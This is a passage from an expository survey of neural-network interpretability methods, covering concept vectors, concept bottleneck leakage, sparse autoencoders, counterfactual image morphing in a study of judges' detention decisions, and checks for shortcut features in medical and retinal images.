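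The accuracy lost by making the classifier readable varied across methods and datasets. A sparse linear layer lost about two points on ImageNet, prototypes lost between zero and 3.5 points on birds, and decision trees on DenseNet121's features lost 18 or more. For tables whose columns already have a meaning, as in the arrest example, a few rules may lose nothing. It is therefore reasonable to try a readable classifier first and measure how much accuracy it loses on the task.

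Rudin's argument about perfect fidelity applies well to Vidal and Schiffer's single tree, which can replace the ensemble it matches, but not to the fuzzy explainer with DeconvNet. That explainer matched the network's decision on every test picture, but it cannot work without the network because it needs that decision to compute the importance scores. Its perfect agreement does not make the black box unnecessary or show that the explainer has captured the network's reasoning.

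For someone who wants to learn from a network, a readable head has a clear advantage over a surrogate because the rule the user reads is the one that makes the decisions. But Rudin's point about many equally good models also means that several readable rules may fit the data equally well, and training will select only one. Accuracy on new data can show that the selected rule is useful, but not that it is the only one worth knowing.

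For images, the dispute concerns only the classifier head. ProtoPNet and sparse linear layers still depend on a deep feature extractor that nobody can read. In a network that predicts sex from retinal images, a readable head might show that "male" depends on five features and give the exact weight of each. An ophthalmologist could not look for any of these features until someone had found out what they correspond to in the eye.

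## Finding concepts in the hidden layers

There are two ways to find out what a network's features correspond to. One is to pick a familiar property, such as the width of a vessel, and look for it inside the network. The other is to start from the network's own features and then try to identify what they represent, which is harder but can reveal a property nobody had thought of.

### Concept vectors

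*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to look for a familiar property. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one hidden layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

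The next step is to measure how the zebra score changes along this direction. For a zebra photograph x, the sensitivity to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v,

where g(x) stands for the activations in the chosen layer and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

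Suppose the layer has two neurons, with average activations of (4, 1) for striped photographs and (1, 5) for random ones. The simplest concept vector is the difference between these averages, (3, −4), which becomes (0.6, −0.8) when scaled to length 1.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −0.2 |
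| 4 | (3, −1) | 2.6 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The gradients differ because the layers above are non-linear. If only one linear layer followed, every photograph would have the same gradient, and the score could only be 0 or 1.

Even two random sets of photographs produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras.

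They also tested TCAV on networks trained on captioned photographs, where some of the captions were wrong. A network that relies on captions should do badly without them, so its accuracy on uncaptioned photographs showed roughly how much it relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed this measure. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps instead could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

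The same study examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores. For level 1, a kind of aneurysm that is more common at level 2 also scored highly, and the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. TCAV thus revealed a likely cause of this error, using signs that doctors already knew.

### How concept vectors mislead

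The TCAV score counts a sensitivity of 0.4 the same as one of 2.6, and it jumps when a sensitivity crosses zero. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show that for a concept with no real influence, the result can remain as random as a coin toss however many examples the user collects. They replace each yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at S = 0. With α = 1, the zebra example scores 0.70. If different striped photographs moved the third sensitivity from −0.2 to 0.1 without changing the others, the ordinary score would jump from 0.75 to 1, but the smooth one would rise only from 0.70 to 0.73.

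The direction can also be wrong. Suppose neuron 1 responds to stripes and bright light, and neuron 2 responds only to bright light. The best stripe detector subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, so a linear classifier finds the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes to a photograph raises only neuron 1, so the difference between the average activations with and without stripes is (1, 0) if both sets of photographs are equally bright. If the gradient of the zebra score is (1, 2), the classifier's direction gives a sensitivity of −1 and the difference of averages gives +1. Stripes would raise the score, so the classifier's direction gives the wrong sign. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found such an error for wings in a network trained on artificial bird pictures, and recommends directions based on the pattern of activations instead of the best separator.

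Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe three further problems. Vectors for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently. A vector for "striped" may also encode "red" if the two often occur together. A vector may also represent stripes only on the left of the image. In their test on skin cancer, using a different set of photographs that lacked the concept substantially changed what the vector meant. They advise computing vectors in several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts before trusting a score.

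Even a correct direction may not have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that made a language model perform four tasks, depending on how much of it Hewitt added to the activations. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a sensitivity, like any gradient, does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision.

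### Concept bottleneck models

Engineers can also build the names in from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named properties, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. In symbols, ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), where the training data contain the true concepts c as well as the true class y. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train one:

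- Independent training teaches g to predict the true concepts, and f to predict the class from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once, minimising λ × (concept error) + (class error).

This approach is appealing because a user can correct the model. If it misses a bone spur on an X-ray, a radiologist can set the bone spur score to 1, which updates the class prediction.

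This works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and joint training rewards the model for storing in them any information that helps predict the class, a problem researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps to predict "male".

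Parisini and colleagues demonstrate it with two yes-or-no concepts and a class that is "yes" if at least one concept is present. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, and that a model gives the first concept these scores:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Class | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 |
| Present | Either | Yes | 0.9 |

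With a cut-off at 0.5, the score is always right about concept 1, but it also reveals the class in every case. We can measure this extra information with mutual information (I), the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another. The true value of concept 1 carries I(c₁; y) = 0.31 bits about the class, while the score carries I(ĉ₁; y) = 0.81 bits. The difference of 0.5 bits is concept-task leakage. The score also has interconcept leakage, because it carries 0.5 bits about concept 2, which is unrelated to concept 1.

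Leakage can make a user's correction harmful. Suppose f relies on this score alone. A user who sees 0.4 and sets it to its true value, 0, changes the model's correct answer, "yes", to "no". Parisini and colleagues found that their two leakage measures strongly predict how well different models respond to such corrections.

For real networks, the information has to be estimated, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of the estimate depends on the classifier used to make it. A low value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. The ordinary bottleneck had a concept-task leakage of 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth had only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and bypasses its concepts,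 so its concept scores don't explain its decisions.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before f uses it and training g and f independently together prevent leakage, but they make the model less accurate whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the list is nearly always incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. On this view, some leakage is benign, provided training also makes the model predict well when a user supplies all the true concepts.

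Leakage makes it harder to learn from the network, but it is also a clue. If a bottleneck of known retinal measurements predicts sex well with leakage and badly without it, the network has found a sign that is not among those measurements, though the bottleneck does not reveal what the sign is.

### Starting without names

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a neuron responds to. A program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats. This is like training, except that the image changes and the network's weights stay fixed. Visualisations of "dumbbell" in an image classifier showed an arm holding the dumbbell. Kim and colleagues later confirmed with TCAV, using 30 pictures per concept, that arms mattered more to this class than the other concepts they tried.

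A visualisation shows only what activates a neuron most strongly. La Rosa describes a neuron that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation, so a user who looked only at the strongest activations would miss some of these concepts.

CRAFT looks for patterns across many neurons. It collects the activations of many image patches in a matrix A, with one row per patch, and factorises it:

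A ≈ UW, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. With the concepts (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a patch whose activations are (4, 3, 3) contains one unit of each. Because the entries of U and W can't be negative, concepts never cancel each other, which makes them easier to read as parts of an image. The user then looks at the patches that contain the most of one concept.

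Sparse autoencoders split the activations into many more features than there are neurons. An autoencoder is a small second network that turns the activations z into a list of features c and then rebuilds z from them:

c = max(0, Ez + b), ẑ = Dc

Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise |z − ẑ|² + λ Σ cᵢ. The first term keeps ẑ close to z, and the second, like the penalty in a sparse linear layer, leaves only a few features active for any one input. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the hidden layer.

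Researchers use an autoencoder instead of reading single neurons because single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping directions. The autoencoder is meant to separate them.

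### Do single neurons have one job?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped to establish the explanation, now attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about 7% have two related functions. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea, as in a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

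A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in a related model's specialised blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

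In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

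This result is weaker than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron with ten unrelated functions would still pass under Shone and Dunlap's count if it performed only one at a time. Cammarata's figure comes from preliminary audits and, as the essay acknowledges, depends on the minimum activation that counts and on what counts as one function. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have several functions.

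inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for the same 2.9% limit, but a larger number: in the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron is readable, a single prediction may involve too many of them for a person to follow. Nobody outside Goodfire had tested the 90% figure by late November.

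Most of this evidence comes from language models. For image classifiers, Cammarata's results suggest that the answer depends on the architecture, since the deep layers of the original InceptionV1 remain messy even after retraining. It makes sense to inspect the neurons first, because this takes little effort, and to train an autoencoder only if they are hard to read.

### Giving a feature a name and catching a wrong one

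The simplest way to name a feature is to look at the images that activate it most and describe what they share. *Intervening in Black Box* automates this for CRAFT's concepts. A language model writes a list of phrases, such as "shade of purple" and "oval petals", and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scores how well each phrase fits each concept. But some phrase always scores highest, even if none is right. The list is also unlikely to include a pattern that nobody has noticed before.

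A name is a hypothesis that a user can test by making predictions from it. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways. Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron's real activations with ones simulated from the description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

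The 95% result comes from the least demanding of these tests, because the alternative was random text. If a neuron responds only to zebra stripes, the vague description "animals" is still enough to distinguish the photographs that activate it most from random ones. A better test uses near misses, such as horses without stripes and striped shirts. If the neuron responds to the shirts but not the horses, "animals" is wrong and "stripes" remains possible.

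A name can fit everything that activates a feature and still miss how the feature affects the output. For example, the automated description of the "John" neuron covered its inputs but did not mention John. The user should therefore also switch the feature off, or increase its activation, and check that the output changes as the name would suggest. As a further safeguard, outside observers who don't know the hypothesis can supply the name.

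The last check is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, as in the randomisation test for heatmaps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that concept searches and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for such a network. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

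### When the recovered concepts are unique

Two users may apply the same method to the same network and find different concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder can return very different features when only its random starting weights change. More careful training may not fix this, because several sets of concepts may fit the activations equally well.

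Suppose two independent concepts, c₁ and c₂, each follow a standard bell curve, and the activations are a linear mixture of them. Then (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Another linear mixture of these two gives exactly the same activations, so no amount of data can show which pair the network uses.

Suppose instead that each image contains only one of the two concepts. Then one value in the original pair is always zero, while both values in the rotated pair are non-zero, so a user who knows that concepts occur one at a time can reject the rotated pair.

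Squires and Ravikumar turn this reasoning into a general theorem. It compares two sets of changes to the concepts, those that the assumed mixing allows and those that the assumed distribution of concepts allows. If the two sets share only harmless changes, such as renumbering the concepts, the concepts are unique. In the bell-curve example, both sets include rotations, so the concepts are not unique. The guarantee depends on these assumptions, and we usually don't know whether a real network's concepts are independent or rarely occur together.

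A user can repeat the extraction with several random starts and keep the features that recur. Studying the classifier's neurons doesn't require this repetition, since there is no second network to retrain, but retraining the classifier may change its neurons.

### Findings read out of hidden features

These methods have begun to yield scientific results, mostly in biology. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on a network that had learned from protein sequences. One feature responded to a short pattern called the Nudix box, and was also active on a protein whose database entry did not mention that pattern. A different database listed the pattern for that protein, which confirmed the reading. The feature had helped find an omission in the first database, but the biology was already known.

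A result from January 2026 comes closer to a discovery. Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente studied a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not previously used as a sign of the disease. They built a simpler classifier on fragment length, and it still worked on an independent group of patients, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the first sample. But fragment length can also depend on how a laboratory stores and processes blood, so a stricter test would need samples from patients and healthy people that the same laboratory had handled in the same way.

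## Altering images and asking people to name the difference

Researchers can also find out what a classifier has learned without examining its hidden layers. They alter an image only as much as needed to change the classifier's output, then ask people to describe the difference. The altered image is called a counterfactual image because it shows how the original would have to look for the classifier to give another answer.

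A heatmap shows which parts of an image affect a classifier's prediction, but not how they would have to change to alter it. Ludwig and Mullainathan computed a saliency map for a network that predicts age from a mug shot, and it highlighted almost everything, because age affects almost every part of a face. It is much easier to describe the difference between a younger and an older version of the same face.

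### How a generator alters an image

The simplest way to alter an image is to compute the gradient of the classifier's score and shift every pixel in the direction that raises the score. Feature visualisation does this too, starting from noise. But very few combinations of pixels look like a face, so a photograph of a face altered this way soon stops looking like a face.

Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell these images from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images. After training, the researchers change the list of numbers instead of the pixels, so that every step still gives a realistic face:

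z′ = z + η∇r(G(z))

Here z is the list, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, r is the classifier's score, ∇r is the gradient of that score with respect to the list, and η is the step size. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the procedure morphing, and one morph takes hundreds of steps.

Suppose the list z has three numbers, which set beard length, face width and lighting, in that order. A classifier predicts that a judge will jail the person with probability r = 0.2 + 0.06z₁ − 0.03z₂, so the gradient is (0.06, −0.03, 0). If z starts at (0, 0, 0) and the steps add up to η = 50, z ends at (3, −1.5, 0), and the prediction rises from 20% to 42.5%. The new face is narrower and has a longer beard, but the lighting is the same because the classifier does not use it.

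### Why pairs of real photographs teach less

Two real photographs with different scores also differ in expression, lighting and much else. As with the forty traits in the first section, most of the differences a person finds will be unrelated to the score.

Ludwig and Mullainathan showed volunteers pairs of real mug shots and asked which person a judge had jailed. The volunteers were right 51.4% of the time, even after ten practice pairs. Another group, shown morphed pairs, started at about the same accuracy but reached 67% after 30 pairs.

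The cleaner pairs may not explain the whole gap, because the right answer was also defined differently. For real pairs it was the judge's actual decision, which even the algorithm predicts poorly, while for morphed pairs it was the algorithm's own prediction, which is fully determined by the face. A fairer test would use real pairs whose algorithm scores differ as much as those of the morphed pairs, and would base feedback on those scores.

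Real examples can also work well if researchers control for other differences. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes a study by Baron and colleagues, who compared notes written by child protection investigators in Michigan. The families in the notes had similar recorded risk but different predicted chances that the investigator would open a case. Baron and colleagues used a language model to identify five themes in the notes, such as evidence that a child was well cared for, which captured about 84% of the notes' predictive signal. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example of morphing text to change a trained predictor's output for this purpose.

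### Predicting whom judges jail

Ludwig and Mullainathan's main study used 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants before trial. The researchers trained a network on 22,696 mug shots to predict these decisions and tested it on 9,604 others.

Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the classifier's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. By comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

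Before using their procedure to find out what the network used besides known features, the researchers tested it on age, a feature they already understood. People who saw pairs of faces morphed by age picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

The researchers then morphed faces to change the predicted chance of jail, which rose from 13% to 41% in one pair. They showed 50 pairs to each of 54 people, who guessed which face had the higher prediction. They paid people for correct guesses and gave them feedback, and this was the group that reached 67%. Other researchers use counterfactual images to teach people a task, but these researchers used the practice to help people put the difference into words.

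Afterwards, the participants described the difference in their own words, such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of the participants had named the same feature, which was how well-groomed the person looked.

The researchers then checked whether this feature mattered in real photographs. A separate group of 343 people rated the grooming of 32,881 real mug shots on a nine-point scale. Predictions were 1.74 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in grooming. Individual ratings of the same photograph correlated only weakly (0.14), but the researchers averaged about 11 ratings for each test photograph, which removes much of the noise.

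### Holding the first feature constant

Grooming explained only part of the predictions, so the researchers ran a second round with grooming held constant. They could not control it directly during morphing because nobody had rated the generated faces for grooming. A second network could have predicted grooming, but its errors would have built up over hundreds of steps.

Instead, they trained a new detention predictor on matched mug shots. They paired each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating, and also matched on skin tone. Grooming then did not help predict who went to jail, so training did not push the new network to rely on it. In the three-number example, matching on beard length would leave face width as the only visible difference.

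The researchers showed the new morphs to 52 people, and about 22% of their comments described a wider, rounder or heavier face. The researchers call this feature "heavy-faced", and ratings of real mug shots again confirmed that it was related to the predictions.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in predicted chance of jail per standard deviation | 1.74 points | 2.17 points |
| Gap in actual detention rates, top against bottom quarter | 5.5 points | 7 points |
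| Gap as a share of the average detention rate | 24% | About 30% |

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted the article, and the main results were similar in those cases.

### Why the researchers did not name the features themselves

Ludwig and Mullainathan compare morphed faces to the inkblots of a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is on their minds. If the researchers had named the features themselves, nobody could have known whether the names came from the procedure or from the researchers' imagination. An answer that many outsiders give independently is more likely to come from the images.

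The answer also did not depend much on which pairs people saw. For each person who named grooming, the researchers looked at others who had seen mostly different pairs. Of these others, 31% also named grooming, compared with 35% of all participants.

Agreement alone is weak evidence, because outsiders may share a stereotype of what a criminal looks like. The ratings of real photographs are stronger evidence, because the link between grooming and the predictions hardly weakened when the researchers controlled for demographics, impressions such as trustworthiness, and people's guesses about whom judges would jail.

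The features also seem to have been new to people who work in the courts. The researchers asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. None mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about real pairs were about as accurate as the algorithm's, but the two together explained roughly twice as much of the judges' decisions as either alone. This suggests the staff were probably using different signs from the algorithm, though the comparison rests on only 360 guesses.

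### How much remains unexplained

The known features and people's guesses together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and adding the two new features raised this to about 27%. Dell and Rambachan conclude that most of what the algorithm uses is still unnamed. But some of the remaining variation may be error, which would not help anyone predict judges' decisions.

We can avoid this problem by comparing how well the named features and the algorithm predict the judges' actual decisions. All the named features together, old and new, explained 2.2% of the variation in those decisions, about two thirds of the 3.3% that the algorithm alone explained. The two new features alone explained 0.6%.

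With the algorithm's prediction held constant, grooming no longer helped predict the decisions, but heavy-facedness still did. The raters had therefore picked up something about heavy faces that the network had missed. Ludwig and Mullainathan could have run more rounds, but each round adds a feature to match on, and they do not know how many rounds they could run before suitable matches run out.

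### What the study shows about judges

A correlation between grooming and release does not prove that grooming affects judges. Well-groomed defendants might be richer, for example, or less likely to use drugs. The correlations remained when the researchers controlled for drug arrests and for ratings of mental health and social status, but other explanations are possible.

Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore ran a laboratory experiment. They morphed synthetic faces to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy-faced, and gave each a randomly chosen criminal charge and prior record. Participants chose which of two defendants they would jail, and more often picked the one who was less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effects were as large as those of raising a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively.

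Because the researchers assigned the faces at random, neither wealth nor a defendant's behaviour in court could explain the result. But the participants were not judges, and the morphs may have changed other aspects of appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the question, such as one that changes defendants' grooming before their hearings.

The study's findings describe how judges decide and do not show that scruffy or thin-faced people commit more crimes. The law tells judges to consider the risk that a defendant will flee or be rearrested, so Ludwig and Mullainathan asked whether judges might be using the face as a sign of that risk. If rearrest risk explained the judges' response to faces, then, given how strongly they responded to predicted rearrest risk, a one-point rise in the face-based prediction would have to come with a 1.14-point rise in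 rearrests. Among released defendants, it came with a rise of only 0.61 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. The researchers cannot observe whether jailed defendants would have been rearrested, and faces may also influence whom the police arrest.

### What a generator can add or leave out

Counterfactual images can mislead if the generator makes changes that the classifier does not respond to. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) used an image model to make people in photographs look innocent or criminal. The two sets could be told apart with about 97% accuracy, but the model had given many of the "criminals" booking placards and mug shot backgrounds, which could explain that accuracy on their own. The researchers then instructed the model to leave these out.

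Other additions are harder to notice than placards. In the three-number example, suppose that bearded men in the training photographs tend to have long hair, and that the generator uses z₁ for both beard and hair length. Every morph with a longer beard then has longer hair too, and people may name the hair even though the classifier ignores it.

Ratings of real photographs might not reveal the mistake, because long hair would still be correlated with the predictions. The user would have to either compare people with similar beards and see whether the predictions still varied with hair length, or alter only the hair and run the classifier again.

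Ludwig and Mullainathan also acknowledge that morphing cannot show a feature the classifier uses if their GAN cannot draw it. *Explaining in Style* (2021) addresses this problem with StylEx, a method that includes the classifier in the generator's training so that the generator learns to represent what the classifier uses. Including the classifier proved crucial where fine details matter, as in photographs of the retina. After training, StylEx searches for a small set of separate attributes that change the classifier's output, whereas a morph can change several features at once.

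*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier to calculate what changes would turn a "healthy" image into a "diseased" one. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the resulting images useful.

### A new sign in heart recordings

The best-known medical use of morphing so far is in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (Obermeyer et al., 2026). Obermeyer and colleagues trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and then morphed low-risk recordings into high-risk ones.

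According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the data included more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 patients in Sweden. The network flagged 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and this group's rate of sudden cardiac death was 7% a year. The standard ultrasound test had failed to flag more than 86% of these patients.

Cardiologists already knew many of the changes in the morphed recordings, but the medical literature had not described a slight slurring of the signal in aVL, one of the views of the heart that an ECG records. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed faint scarring that could explain the slurring, but the researchers have not confirmed this with tissue samples. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research was needed before doctors could use such findings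 to choose patients for implanted defibrillators.

One of the journal's referees was surprised that a single view mattered so much and asked whether morphing from other ECGs gave the same result. In a further analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the information predicting death was spread across many views, although the visible change was concentrated in aVL. A doctor who learned to recognise the slurring would therefore have only part of the information the network uses. Another referee noted that the pattern was related to a known condition, a block in one branch of the heart's wiring. The researchers found that the pattern added information beyond the usual measure of that condition, about as much as that measure provided.

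### People or language models as namers

Language models can now name the difference instead of people. *Towards Interpretable Counterfactual Generation via Multimodal Autoregression* (2025) introduces ProgEmu, a model that produces an altered chest X-ray and a written description of the changes. It starts from a prompt about how a disease might progress, not from a classifier's score. Because the same model makes the image and describes it, its descriptions are not an independent check, unlike those from Ludwig and Mullainathan's outsiders.

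Dell and Rambachan point out that people and language models may notice different things in the same examples, and that researchers have hardly compared the two systematically. They also show that naming features can lose information. In survey answers about inflation, 20 features from a sparse autoencoder raised the explained variation in people's inflation expectations from 10.8% to 16.7%. When the researchers replaced these features with the concepts a language model had named, the figure was 14.7%, a loss of about a third of the gain.

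Automated naming also makes it easy to produce many hypotheses, and some will fit the data by chance. Dell and Rambachan cite a system that generated 3,296 candidates, of which only 13 remained after a statistical correction for testing so many.

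## Checking extracted features on new data, with the retina as the worked case

A feature can affect a network's output and have an accurate name but still not separate the classes outside the data that the network learned from. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that machine learning may find an answer that holds in one group of patients but not in patients more generally. To test whether a feature separates the classes in new images, a user has to measure the feature itself in those images, without the network.

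### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical images contain many features that predict a diagnosis without being part of the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) mentions hospital markers, scanner artefacts, patients' demographics and differences in resolution. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites studies in which networks used the site where a chest X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks on the skin, and chest drains.

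Doctors insert a tube called a chest drain to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs can score well by detecting the tube, because it is common in patients with the diagnosis and rare in others. A radiologist who learned this feature from the network would learn nothing new about lungs. A network that relies on the tube would also do worst on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

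A tube is easy to recognise once a heatmap marks it, but some shortcuts are invisible to people. Networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which experts see no sign of it. If race and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, a network may use the image features that reveal race to predict the diagnosis.

Networks for retinal images have similar problems. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), an ophthalmologist reviewed 19 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from RETFound, a network trained on retinal photographs. The researchers had picked 16 because they were among the best at predicting an eye disease, and three because they predicted age. The ophthalmologist saw the six images that activated each feature most, without knowing why the feature had been picked, and judged 13 features clinically meaningful. An automated check had flagged four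 of the other six as responding to the image's border or quality. A feature that responds to poor image quality can still reflect a real effect of disease rather than a shortcut, because a cataract clouds the lens and blurs the photograph.

### Equally accurate networks can rely on different signs

Two equally accurate networks can still disagree about many photographs. Suppose each gives the right sex for 80 of 100 retinal photographs. If both are wrong about the same 20, they agree on all 100. If they have no errors in common, they agree on only 60 and probably rely on different signs.

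Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, compared networks trained to predict sex from raw retinal photographs with networks trained on normalised ones, which have stronger contrast and more even colour. The predictions of the two kinds of network overlapped little, which suggests that colour carries information about sex that the networks trained on normalised photographs could not use.

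Published heatmaps for this task vary too. Delavari and colleagues report that Poplin's maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of samples and the vessels in 71%. In a different network, designed to be interpretable, most of the evidence for "male" came from the disc and most of the evidence for "female" came from the macula, the area around the fovea. The studies also used different data and explanation methods, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a user who studies only one network may miss real signs that another network uses.

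### Outside data, retraining and repeated extraction

Data from other sources can expose a shortcut that exists only in the original collection. If a scanner's artefact predicts disease because one hospital used that scanner for its sickest patients, the link should disappear in another hospital's data. Outside data do not help when the shortcut exists everywhere, as with chest drains in X-rays. The user then has to hold the suspected sign constant, for instance by testing the network only on X-rays without a drain.

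Retraining the network from new random weights shows whether a feature depends on one training run, and repeating the extraction with another method shows whether it depends on the method. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) made both comparisons for networks that predict which protein fragments an immune cell will recognise. The explanations were similar across three random starts, but could differ between methods applied to the same network, which retraining alone would not have revealed.

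A sign that recurs in ten networks trained on the same photographs may still be specific to those photographs, so the user also needs to measure it directly on new ones. The retina study by Delavari and colleagues is a good example because it covers the whole process from training a network to teaching people.

### From a network to 14 hypotheses

Delavari and colleagues draw hypotheses from pictures of a network's behaviour, as other scientists do from observations of nature. Their procedure has four phases: training a network, forming hypotheses ("Inspiration"), a first test ("Exploration") and a second test ("Verification"). Each test uses photographs that no earlier phase has used.

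In the first phase, they used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes to train, tune and test a network. Of these, 3,146 came from ODIR, a public collection from several hospitals, and 1,600 from Vancouver General Hospital. They kept each patient's photographs in the same part of the data so the network could not score well by recognising patients. They also mirrored the photographs of right eyes so the optic disc was always on the same side.

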